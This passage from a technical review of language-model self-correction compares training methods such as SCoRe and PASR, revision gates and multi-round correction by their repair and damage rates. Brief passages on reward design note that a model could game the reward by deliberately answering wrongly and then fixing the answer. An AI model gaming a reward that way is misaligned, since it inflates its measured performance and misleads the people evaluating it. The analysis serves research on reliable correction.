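| Training | First attempt → second | Correction rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% → 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% → 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with correct pairs | 53.6% → 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
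| Pair-SFT | 52.4% → 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs | 55.0% → 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% → 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Adding correct pairs to the STaR data reduced the damage rate from 35.4% to 4.1%, but it also halved the correction rate. Adding them to the Pair-SFT data stopped the model from fixing or spoiling anything. The effect of adding correct pairs can therefore differ greatly between correctors, and it is hard to predict from the share of flawed drafts alone. Pair-SFT had a fairly low damage rate even when every training draft was wrong, perhaps partly because the trained models often made no edits.

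Kumar and colleagues identified two causes of failure. The first is distribution shift. The training drafts came from the original model, but training changes the model and therefore the mistakes in its drafts. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting the training drafts but worse at correcting its own.

A similar gap appeared in programming when the models revised their own answers to HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Pair-SFT lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, while SCoRe raised it by 12.2. On a separate test of repairing another model's faulty programs, Pair-SFT fixed 59.8% and SCoRe 60.6%, so testing only on faulty programs would have missed the gap.

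The second cause is that the model learns to copy its first answer, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. A model can score well in training either by learning to improve a poor first answer or by learning to give the best possible first answer and then repeat it. If it can learn the answers to the training problems, both strategies get the maximum score, but only the first helps it correct mistakes on new problems.

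Collapse comes from the opposite mismatch to the one that causes over-correction. As first answers to the training problems improve, few wrong drafts remain, and the corrector practises mostly on drafts it should leave alone. The model still makes many mistakes on new problems, but it has learned to repeat them.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model writes both the draft and the revision, so the drafts change along with the model. This addresses distribution shift. Collapse needs a separate remedy, because ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts also taught the model to stop changing its answers. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

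1. The model earns a reward for a correct second attempt. A strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model, so it can't succeed just by answering better the first time.
2. Training rewards both attempts. The second also earns a bonus for fixing a wrong answer and a penalty for spoiling a right one.

If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt's reward in stage two is

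r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these rewards:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 |

A right revision earns 11 points more than a wrong one whether the draft was right or wrong, because the formula can be rewritten as 11r₂ − 10r₁ and the model can no longer change r₁ when it writes the revision. The bonus therefore doesn't make spoiling a right answer any worse relative to failing to fix a wrong one, and the model should still edit whenever it is more likely to fix the draft than to spoil it. The bonus instead makes the second attempt count 11 times as much in training, compared with the first attempt and with the penalties for moving away from the original model. A designer who considered damage worse than a missed error would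 need a penalty for damage larger than the bonus for a repair.

SCoRe also scores the attempts separately, so the first attempt earns only its own reward. If the first attempt received part of the bonus, the model could increase its reward by deliberately answering wrongly and then fixing the answer.

### Mostly less damage in mathematics, mostly more repair in code

Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash spoiled 79 of its 263 right answers on MATH when it revised them, and fixed 23 of its 237 wrong ones. After training, it spoiled 7 of 300 right answers and fixed 29 of 200 wrong ones. As shares of all 500 problems, damage fell from 15.8% to 1.4% and repairs rose from 4.6% to 5.8%. Revision had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points and now raised it by 4.4, and 14.4 points of that 15.6-point improvement came from doing less damage. The first-attempt accuracy at which revision breaks even rose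 from about 24% to 86%.

In one of the new repairs, the problem was to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n itself leaves a remainder of 2. The first attempt multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1. The second reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying and got the right answer, 3.

The pattern was different in code, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on HumanEval. The correction rate rose from 17% to 32%, while the damage rate fell from 9% to 6%. The untrained model did much less damage in code than in mathematics, so training had less damage to prevent.

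SCoRe also improved first attempts, and some of that gain was possible without any correction. The original model, when trained only to answer once, got 61.8% of MATH problems right on its first attempt. That is a fairer no-correction baseline than the 52.6% it scored before training, and SCoRe's final 64.4% is 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems. When the model trained to answer once was asked to revise its answers, its accuracy fell to 59.4%, so a model with better first answers can still make them worse by revising.

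The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Revision was also a good use of extra computation. Taking the most common answer from 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each one raised it by 10.5. With repeated revision, accuracy rose only slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

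### When copying returns

SCoRe's first stage depends on a model's two attempts differing enough that training can change the second without changing the first. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's attempts did not. When its second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A penalty that kept the first attempt from changing also kept the second from changing, and the reward fell to zero during training. The reward didn't collapse when the researchers removed the penalty or began by training the model to write two different answers.

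Cho and colleagues replaced the penalty with a single reward for the whole exchange. It equals half the first program's score plus the improvement from first to second, or r₂ − 0.5r₁, where each score r is the share of tests that the program passes. They didn't reward improvement alone because a model could then gain by worsening its first answer. Their formula halves that incentive but doesn't remove it. A program that fails every test followed by one that passes them all gets a reward of 1, while two programs that pass every test get 0.5. They still report large improvements over earlier methods on two sets of programming problems.

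Collapse doesn't always lower accuracy much. *PAG* compares its method, in which the model revises only after finding an error, with a reimplementation of SCoRe and with plain reinforcement learning on two attempts. The table gives accuracy on the same 500 MATH problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B: first → final | Llama 3 8B: first → final |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% |
| Two attempts, plain | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% |
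| SCoRe, reimplemented | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% |
| *PAG* | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% |

With plain training, the share of answers that Qwen changed fell sharply, as Kumar and colleagues had seen with Gemini. Yet plain training did as well as SCoRe on both models. Google hadn't released its SCoRe code, so the reimplementation may be missing something. Still, the results suggest that SCoRe's first stage isn't necessary for every model, and that a model that has almost stopped changing its answers can still make good changes.

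*MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes another way to separate the two attempts, for models that write code to reproduce a chart. Its training starts by generating one draft and several revisions of it, so differences in reward reflect only the revisions. The study considered an extra reward for improving on the draft and tried counting the draft's own score, but counting only the final attempt's score worked best.

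A low damage rate alone doesn't show whether a corrector has learned to leave good answers alone or has collapsed into copying every draft. Pair-SFT with correct pairs never made a correct answer wrong, but a program that returned its input unchanged would achieve the same result. The test is whether the corrector still changes wrong drafts.

### Refining before the answer is finished

All these correctors start only once a draft or sentence is complete. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models to refine their reasoning as they write it. Its method, ProActive Self-Refinement (PASR), lets the model start a marked passage at any point to correct a mistake, add missing information, improve its approach or return to the question. The model can also finish without refining anything.

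During training, another language model scores each finished answer against a reference. The method compares this score with the average for several answers that the model wrote without refinement. The reward is +1 if the finished answer is clearly better, −1 if it is clearly worse, and −0.5 if it is about the same. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, this reward penalizes needless changes.

Suppose that refining improves an answer with probability h and worsens it with probability m, and that an answer without refinement earns zero from this part of the reward. Refining then pays on average only if

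h > (1 + m) / 3

Even a refinement that could never do harm needs a better than one-in-three chance of helping.

Comparing with an average weakens this rule. If the model normally gets a question right half the time, a right answer beats the average whether or not the refinement contributed anything, so a needless refinement in a right answer gets +1. The penalty for needless refinement works only on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

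Across ten benchmarks, PASR raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 55.9 to 61.7 and that of Qwen3-8B from 60.9 to 69.1. Some results got worse. For example, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.7 to 57.0 on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The penalty for needless changes seems to matter. When Han and colleagues rewarded every refinement regardless of its effect, the model refined needlessly and the average for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 56.2. Supervised training on good examples of refinement was also much less effective than PASR, with averages of 57.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 52.6 for Qwen3-8B.

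Han and colleagues also counted changed answers on 384 questions. The original model got 267 wrong, and PASR answered 235 of those correctly, a correction rate of 88%. About 5% of all answers went from right to wrong, a damage rate of roughly 16% among the answers that were originally right. These rates aren't comparable with SCoRe's, because they compare the model's answers before training with its answers after. Better first reasoning and ordinary variation between answers could account for many of the changes. The sample also seems unusual, since accuracy rose from about 30% to 87%, far more than on the benchmarks.

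PASR scored higher than SCoRe on average in these tests, but the comparison is weak evidence about SCoRe because Han and colleagues trained their version on ready-made preference pairs, while the original method depends on the model's own drafts.

### What each method needs

| Method | Training material | Source of the training signal | Works with a generator that can't be retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
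| Aligner | Drafts and corrected answers, some of them identical | The corrections themselves | Yes |
| Stream Aligner | The same, sentence by sentence | The corrections themselves | Yes, if it can continue from edited text |
| SCoRe | Problems with known answers or tests | An automatic check of both attempts | No |
| PASR | Questions with reference answers | A judge model and several unrefined answers per question | No |

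The Aligners suit tasks such as giving advice, where no program can check an answer but people can write a better one. Because they learn to imitate their training targets, they can do little to improve drafts that are already better than those targets. SCoRe doesn't have this limit, but it needs a reliable automatic check during training.

SCoRe and PASR train the generator and corrector together, so a new generator needs new training. An Aligner can correct a new generator's drafts without retraining, although it learned from drafts by models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, released in 2023.

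## 2025 to 2026: measuring repair and damage separately

The net scores published for the Aligners don't show how many good answers those correctors made worse, and the totals that Huang and colleagues published for critique-and-revise loops only put bounds on how much damage the loops could have done. More researchers now keep paired records, which show whether each answer was right before and after revision.

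Without such records, a net change of zero is hard to interpret. In *Rethinking Video Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lets a model request closer views of a video before settling on an answer. Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 53.16% on 3,200 questions both with and without the system, which had fixed 250 wrong answers and spoiled 250 right ones. OLMo-3-7B also showed no net change when Zhang had it revise its GSM8K answers, with 533 right before and after. But none of its answers changed between right and wrong, because the software kept the first answer unless the model explicitly asked to change it. A perfect gate, one that blocked every harmful change and kept every repair, would raise Qwen's score by 7.8 points but would not change OLMo's.

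Paired records also let researchers compare how much damage different methods do. *AMTFV* (2026) describes a method that uses software tools to check mathematical solutions. The paper reports that this method made 2.8% of right answers wrong, compared with 3.7% and 4.2% for two versions of an earlier method.

### Two models in opposite roles

Reitich had two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, answer the same 500 arithmetic problems. Each model then solved the problems again after seeing the other's worked solutions.

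| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 419 | 173 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Accuracy | 83.8% → 67.4% | 34.6% → 85.2% |

Mistral solved only about a third of the problems on its own, so most of the solutions it gave Llama were presumably wrong, and Llama often followed them. Mistral benefited greatly from Llama's solutions, but Llama had already scored 83.8% on its own, so using both models gained only 1.4 points, or seven problems, over using Llama alone.

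The order of the inputs can also change the rates. In another test, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems, and a Qwen 2.5 model chose one. Reitich counted the first answer as the draft. Shuffling the answers before giving them to Qwen lowered final accuracy by five problems, from 79.5% to 77.0%, while the estimated correction rate rose from 25.5% to 34.9% and the damage rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. In the original order, Qwen had chosen the first answer 79% of the time, so its low damage rate came partly from a preference for whichever answer appeared first rather than from recognising good drafts.

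### When rates from one set of tasks fail on another

Correction and damage rates describe past results exactly, but they predict new results only if the new tasks are similar to the old ones. In the invented example below, a corrector helps on easy problems and does harm on hard ones. The last column combines the two kinds of problem.

| | Easy | Hard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
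| Right at first | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Correction rate | 60% | 10% | 18.3% |
| Damage rate | 2% | 20% | 8.4% |
| Actual change in right answers | +42 | −50 | −8 |
| Change predicted from combined rates | −57.5 | +49.5 | −8 |

The combined rates give the right result for an even mixture of hard and easy problems. On hard problems alone, they would predict a large gain where there was a large loss, and on easy problems alone, a loss where there was a gain.

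Reitich measured this effect with arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, using the set-up in which Mistral saw Llama's solutions. Reitich estimated the rates from two samples of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. When the mix of levels stayed the same, predictions from the combined rates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the third sample was reweighted to a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points. Part of the remaining error arose because there were fewer examples for estimating each level's rates.

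Real tasks seldom have such labels. Reitich tried six simple features of GSM8K questions, such as their length, in a test where a model chose between two answers. The number of sentences was the most informative. Choosing lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 51.5% on questions with six or more sentences and raised it on shorter ones. This is weak evidence for a rule based on sentence count, because the loss was only three problems and Reitich picked the feature after seeing the results.

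Repair and damage rates don't need to be precise when the harm is large. In the test where Llama saw Mistral's solutions, rates from two samples correctly predicted a loss at every level of complexity in the third. Keeping Llama's first answers on that basis preserved an average accuracy of 84.9%, while always revising would have reduced it to 64.9%.

### Revision across 29 open-weight models

Zhang's study, published in September 2026, covers 29 open-weight models with up to 123 billion parameters. The models revised their own answers on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The study includes 82 of the 87 possible combinations of model and benchmark.

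| Benchmark | Models tested | Models that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 |

BoolQ's high starting scores may explain part of its poor result. Its questions also have only two possible answers, so changing a right answer always makes it wrong.

Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain on GSM8K, described in the opening section, was the net result of 381 repaired answers and 44 spoiled ones. Its damage rate of 19.1% is uncertain because only 230 answers were right at first, and Zhang gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.2% to 24.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained less, 6.5 points, but spoiled only 4.2% of its right answers.

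Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for Llama3-8B, an older model of the same size. This gap strengthens the earlier suspicion that part of Llama-3.1-8B's gain came from more readable answers.

Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, using 11 models and the same first answers each time. Average accuracy fell with every prompt, but least with the neutral one, which told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Prompts that pushed harder for a change increased damage more than repairs.

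### A gate that rescued revision and one that blocked it

Zhang then trained gates to determine, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a revision. A gate's inputs include the model's confidence and whether the software could read the answer. The training examples were earlier cases in which revision helped or did harm. The table shows accuracy under three policies.

| Model and benchmark | Keep first answers | Revise everything | Use the gate |
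|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revision lowered accuracy by 8.5 points without the gate and raised it by 5.2 points with the gate. If the initial, ungated and gated scores all come from the same questions, unrestricted revision must have repaired at least 5.2% of all answers, because the gate could not otherwise have produced that gain. Since accuracy still fell by 8.5 points without the gate, revision must also have spoiled at least 13.7% of all answers, or about 17% of those that were initially correct. The gate evidently blocked most of that damage while keeping many repairs.

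For Qwen3-Coder-30B, revision would have gained 27.6 points, but the gate left accuracy unchanged. It seems to have blocked nearly every revision. This gate would look harmless if compared only with first answers, so a gate's score should also be compared with the score from revising everything. For Llama, 25.6 points of the gate's apparent 26.2-point gain come from revision itself.

Zhang also used a selector to choose one of the three policies for each model-benchmark pair. The selector could in principle avoid both mistakes, but in ten of the 82 pairs, the policy it chose scored below the first answers.

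Zhang calls the results for gates and selectors exploratory. The surviving records don't show whether the examples used to tune each gate were separate from those used to test it, so the 86.0% may be too optimistic. Zhang could check complete paired records for only two GSM8K runs. In one of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its length limit on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts. Prompts and length limits also differed between models. The study includes no commercial frontier models, so it provides little evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

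Smaller models may offer gates little to work with. Chen and colleagues derive the minimum a gate must achieve. If c and d are the rates among the drafts it sends for revision, then the gate helps only when

share of bad drafts sent / share of good drafts sent > pd / ((1 − p)c)

For the corrector in the opening example (c = 0.35, d = 0.05) and drafts that are 95% good, the right-hand side is 2.7, so a bad draft must be at least 2.7 times as likely as a good one to be sent to the corrector. In tests on models with at most 12 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues counted only changes between readable answers. The smallest models changed many answers, but their confidence did not reliably predict which changes would help. The larger models had more informative confidence scores but few useful changes to select. Only one combination of model and task met the requirement, and its gain on separate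 data was negligible.

### Repeated correction as a two-state chain

Many critique-and-revise loops run for several rounds. In a simple model of such a loop, each answer is either right or wrong. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability c, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability d. If c and d stay the same in every round and don't depend on earlier rounds, the process is a two-state Markov chain.

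If accuracy after t rounds is p_t, then after one more round it is

p_(t+1) = p_t(1 − d) + (1 − p_t)c = c + (1 − c − d)p_t

Accuracy stops changing when one more round leaves it the same. Calling that level p* gives

p* = c + (1 − c − d)p*, so p* = c / (c + d)

This long-run accuracy is the same as the break-even point for a single round. At p*, repairs and damage cancel out, so one more round neither helps nor harms. Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation shows how quickly accuracy approaches it:

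p_t − p* = (1 − c − d)^t × (p_0 − p*)

With c = 0.35 and d = 0.05, each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 87.5%. The table shows this for the weakest and strongest generators from the opening example.

| Rounds of correction | Starting at 60% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 81.6% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 87.5% |

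After ten rounds, the strong generator has lost nearly all of its 35-point lead. The final accuracy depends only on the corrector. As long as c and d add up to less than 1, accuracy keeps moving in the same direction as in the first round, whether up or down, by smaller and smaller amounts.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* tests these predictions over five rounds on eight benchmarks. The researchers measured the rates in one round, and the curves predicted from those rates closely matched the observed ones. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy was still about the same. Their procedure suits the Markov model well because in each round they asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer.

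Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, apply the same model to newer systems. They recommend another round of correction only when c/d is larger than p/(1 − p), which is the break-even condition in another form. Across three benchmarks, o3-mini gained 3.4 points from repeated correction, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. Other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy, so even a strong model can make its answers worse by revising them.

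They then tested a prompt that made GPT-4o mini verify its answer before revising it. The damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A damage rate of 2% can't cause a 6.2-point loss in a single round, so the loss must have built up over several. The tiny gain also shows that the new prompt led to very few lasting repairs. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent damage, but that real gains require a higher correction rate, which probably needs training.

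In their tests, a damage rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't. The threshold varies with a model's initial accuracy, p, and the share of its errors it repairs, c, because the break-even damage rate is c(1 − p)/p. A model that is right 95% of the time and repairs 10% of its errors breaks even at a damage rate of about 0.5%, but a weaker model can have a much higher rate without losing accuracy. *BiVerify* (2026), which describes a method of checking mathematical solutions forwards and backwards, reports a rise in accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. The method repaired 261 answers and spoiled 22, which implies a damage rate of about 4%.

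### Why the rates change between rounds

With constant repair and damage rates, a corrector that never spoiled a right answer would eventually fix every wrong one, even if it repaired only 1% of errors per round. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions, where repeated guesses will eventually hit the right option, but much less so for questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

Some errors are easier to repair than others, and a loop removes the easy ones first. Suppose half of a model's errors are slips, each with a 60% chance of repair per round, and the rest are misunderstandings that it never repairs. Of 100 wrong answers, the first round fixes 30, the second fixes 12 of the remaining 70, and the third fixes about 5 of the remaining 58. The correction rate falls from 30% to 17% and then to 8%. If the damage rate stays at 2%, the break-even accuracy falls from 94% to 90%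 and then to 81%. A generator with 85% accuracy could therefore improve in the first two rounds and start getting worse in the third.

Several studies have found errors that persist through repeated attempts to correct them. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 trivia questions wrongly and failed to correct them on its first retry. One of those answers was right after the next turn, two by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. Starting a new chat fixed none of them. Supplying the right answer, in various wordings, fixed 75% to 95%. The model could therefore change its answers when given the right ones, but it rarely found them itself.

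*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) also found that persistent errors were harder to fix. It tested whether a wrong answer partway through a model's reasoning became right after a short continuation. When the wrong answer differed from most of the model's recent answers, Qwen3 recovered 31.3% of the time and a DeepSeek model 27.9%. When it matched all of them, the rates were 10.3% and 5.4%. In programming, *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) reports that recovery through repeated repair depended overwhelmingly on the task.

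Right answers also differ in how likely they are to become wrong. The *BiVerify* method repaired 288 wrong answers at some point but later made 27 of them wrong again (9.4%), more than twice the rate for answers that had been right from the start. A two-state chain can't capture this difference because it gives every right answer the same chance of becoming wrong.

Knowing only whether an answer is right can still be enough to predict the result of a short sequence of steps. Reitich tested a two-step sequence in which Mistral was given Llama's solution and a Qwen 2.5 model then checked the resulting answer. Within each sample, rates measured separately for the two steps predicted their combined result fairly well on average. Two steps are too few to show whether the prediction would hold over a long loop.

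### Wrong drafts left in context

A wrong draft can also make a correct revision less likely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how models solved problems from scratch and after seeing one or two wrong solutions. They told the models to verify each solution before writing their own. The table gives accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers chose problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time.

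| Model | From scratch | After one wrong solution | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The middle column is a correction rate, because every starting solution in it was wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, discarding a wrong draft and starting again worked nearly three times as often as revising it. Revising instead of starting again lowered the success rate much less for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and on some other competition problems it didn't lower their success rate at all.

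Wrong drafts influenced the models even when the models did not copy them. In Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were. Labelling the draft as wrong and warning the model not to copy it did not remove the effect. Rewriting or filtering wrong drafts before the model saw them helped, as did training the model to start again after it had judged a draft wrong, but neither fully restored the accuracy of starting from scratch.

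Contextual drag doesn't necessarily make the rates change from round to round. If a loop shows the model only the latest draft, a wrong draft may lower c by the same amount each time. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell gradually in such a loop, as the Markov model predicts for any model that starts above its long-run level. A loop that keeps all previous attempts, as *Self-Refine* does, is more likely to make the rates change. In the table, a second wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by another 15 points, though it made little difference to most of the other models.

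Voting across several revised solutions can limit the damage from individual revisions. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions, put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and take the most common final answer. Later rounds continued to correct wrong voted answers, and right ones seldom became wrong. Revisions of single solutions were much less reliable. On 500 MATH problems, the specialised mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.6% with this method, compared with 79.0% when voting without revision.

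That comparison favours revision, because the method makes 13 model calls per solution and plain voting makes one. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with extra rounds. On a small set of competition problems, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% with two rounds, 35.0% with three, 42.5% with four and 40.0% with five. Each problem was worth 2.5 points, so much of this variation could be chance, but the scores do not show the smooth rise that constant rates predict.

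### Are stronger models' errors harder to fix?

Within a loop, the errors that survive are clearly harder to fix than the ones that disappear. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* separately proposes that a stronger model's errors are harder to fix from the start. Under this "error depth hypothesis", strong models mostly make deep errors, such as misreading a problem, while weak models make more calculation mistakes.

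The study's main evidence is that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku did. The types of error also fit the hypothesis. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The gap in repair rates widened over up to three rounds of checking and solving again, with GPT-3.5 repairing 67.9% of its errors, Claude 60.8%, and DeepSeek 20.0%. If each model had kept its single-attempt correction rate for three rounds, the figures would have been about 61%, 64%, and 42%. Only DeepSeek fell far short of its projected figure, as expected if most of its errors were deep.

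But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five of them in a single attempt. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. All three models are now old. They also classified their own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not recognise that it did.

Newer results from the video study by Zhang and colleagues show the opposite pattern. The table covers 1,000 questions about brief details of physical actions, such as which foot a player used. The starting accuracies are calculated from the published rates and gains.

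| Model | Accuracy without extra views | Correction rate | Damage rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 56% | 33.4% | 20.6% | +3.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 64% | 59.5% | 14.2% | +12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 61.0% | 5.2% | +11.3 |

The stronger models repaired a larger share of their errors and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the highest starting accuracy of the five models tested, still gained 7.3 points. Qwen 3.7 Flash, the weakest model in the table, also used the system least. It stopped after its first response on 55.7% of question groups, often before it had seen any extra views.

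These results don't refute the error depth hypothesis, because the video models could obtain new evidence, while the models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* had only their original problem and solution. A video model that missed a brief movement can easily fix the resulting error once it sees the movement clearly. The video comparison also used separate runs with different prompts, so some apparent repairs and damage reflect ordinary variation between answers.

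Comparing models that correct themselves also confounds two effects, because a stronger model may make errors that are harder to correct but is itself a better corrector. Testing the hypothesis properly would require giving drafts from generators of different strengths to the same corrector.

The newest models still vary widely in how well they revise. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decide whether a recommendation from a faulty simulator remains valid, then review their decisions. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were already good at rejecting invalid recommendations, and they improved mainly by restoring valid ones that they had wrongly rejected at first.

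## Speech and code: whether outside evidence stops the damage

Most of the correctors described so far had only the draft and the original question to work from. In speech recognition and programming, a corrector can also check the draft against outside evidence, such as the recording of the speaker or the result of running the program. Researchers have compared correctors with and without such evidence on the same drafts.

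### Why text-only correctors replace rare words

In speech recognition, the draft is the transcript that a recogniser produces from a recording. The usual score is the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The do-nothing baseline is the WER of the unedited transcript.

A language model can correct a transcript without the recording by looking for words that don't fit their context. This works when a recognition error produces nonsense, such as "how many rafelles" for "how many refills". But correct words can be unusual too. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a corrector that changed the correct transcript "cub bear teased his papa" to "cub bear asked his papa".

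They suggest that word frequency may explain the change. Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only 7 times. By Bayes' rule, and ignoring context, that ratio of about 61 to 1 would justify the edit only if the recogniser wrote "teased" for a spoken "asked" at least 1/61 as often as for a spoken "teased". The words sound so different that such errors are probably much rarer than that. A corrector without the audio can only infer from spelling how alike two words sound, so it may rely too much on frequency.

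Kudryavtsev and colleagues found a similar pattern in Russian scientific sentences read by a speech synthesiser. When Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its own transcripts without the audio, the share of technical terms it got right fell from 69.0% to 66.1%. The word error rate roughly doubled, but the character error rate almost quadrupled, which suggests the model was replacing whole words rather than adjusting their spelling.

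Text-only correction can still help if the corrector is restrained. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o first checks whether a transcript contains an error. If so, it locates the suspect word, writes out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and chooses one. The pronunciation partly makes up for the missing audio. The system keeps the original transcript if a final check finds the answer badly formatted or the reasoning incomplete. The method lowered the WER on clean English audiobook recordings from 3.35% to 3.19%, and the character error rate on a Chinese test set from 5.17% to 4.06%.

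### The same transcripts with and without the audio

To test what the recording adds, Kudryavtsev and colleagues had Gemini correct its own transcripts and those of a separate recogniser, each with and without the audio. The table shows the share of error-free transcripts that gained at least one error, and the WER before and after correction. The WERs after correction are calculated from the published changes.

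| Draft and recordings | Spoiled: text only | Spoiled: with audio | WER of drafts | WER: text only | WER: with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, synthetic Russian | 31.9% | 2.6% | 2.39% | 5.17% | 2.25% |
| Own, Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 10.04% | 9.66% | 9.21% |
| Own, English medical | 12.8% | 2.3% | 17.65% | 16.77% | 16.86% |
| Separate, synthetic Russian | 18.1% | 2.6% | 3.95% | 3.26% | 1.78% |
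| Separate, Russian audiobooks | 4.0% | 3.0% | 7.29% | 6.81% | 5.64% |
| Separate, English medical | 13.8% | 6.9% | 16.06% | 16.11% | 14.54% |

In all six comparisons, Gemini spoiled fewer error-free transcripts when it had the audio. With it, Gemini left "loss of hair" unchanged and correctly replaced "see you soon" with "seizure" and "oxyconosol" with "oxiconazole". The rates for audiobooks and medical dictation are rough, because each set had fewer than 300 recordings and few of the drafts were error-free.

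On Gemini's own medical transcripts, the overall WER hides this benefit. To explain why, the researchers split the improvement in WER into three parts, each as a share of the reference words:

improvement = words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed

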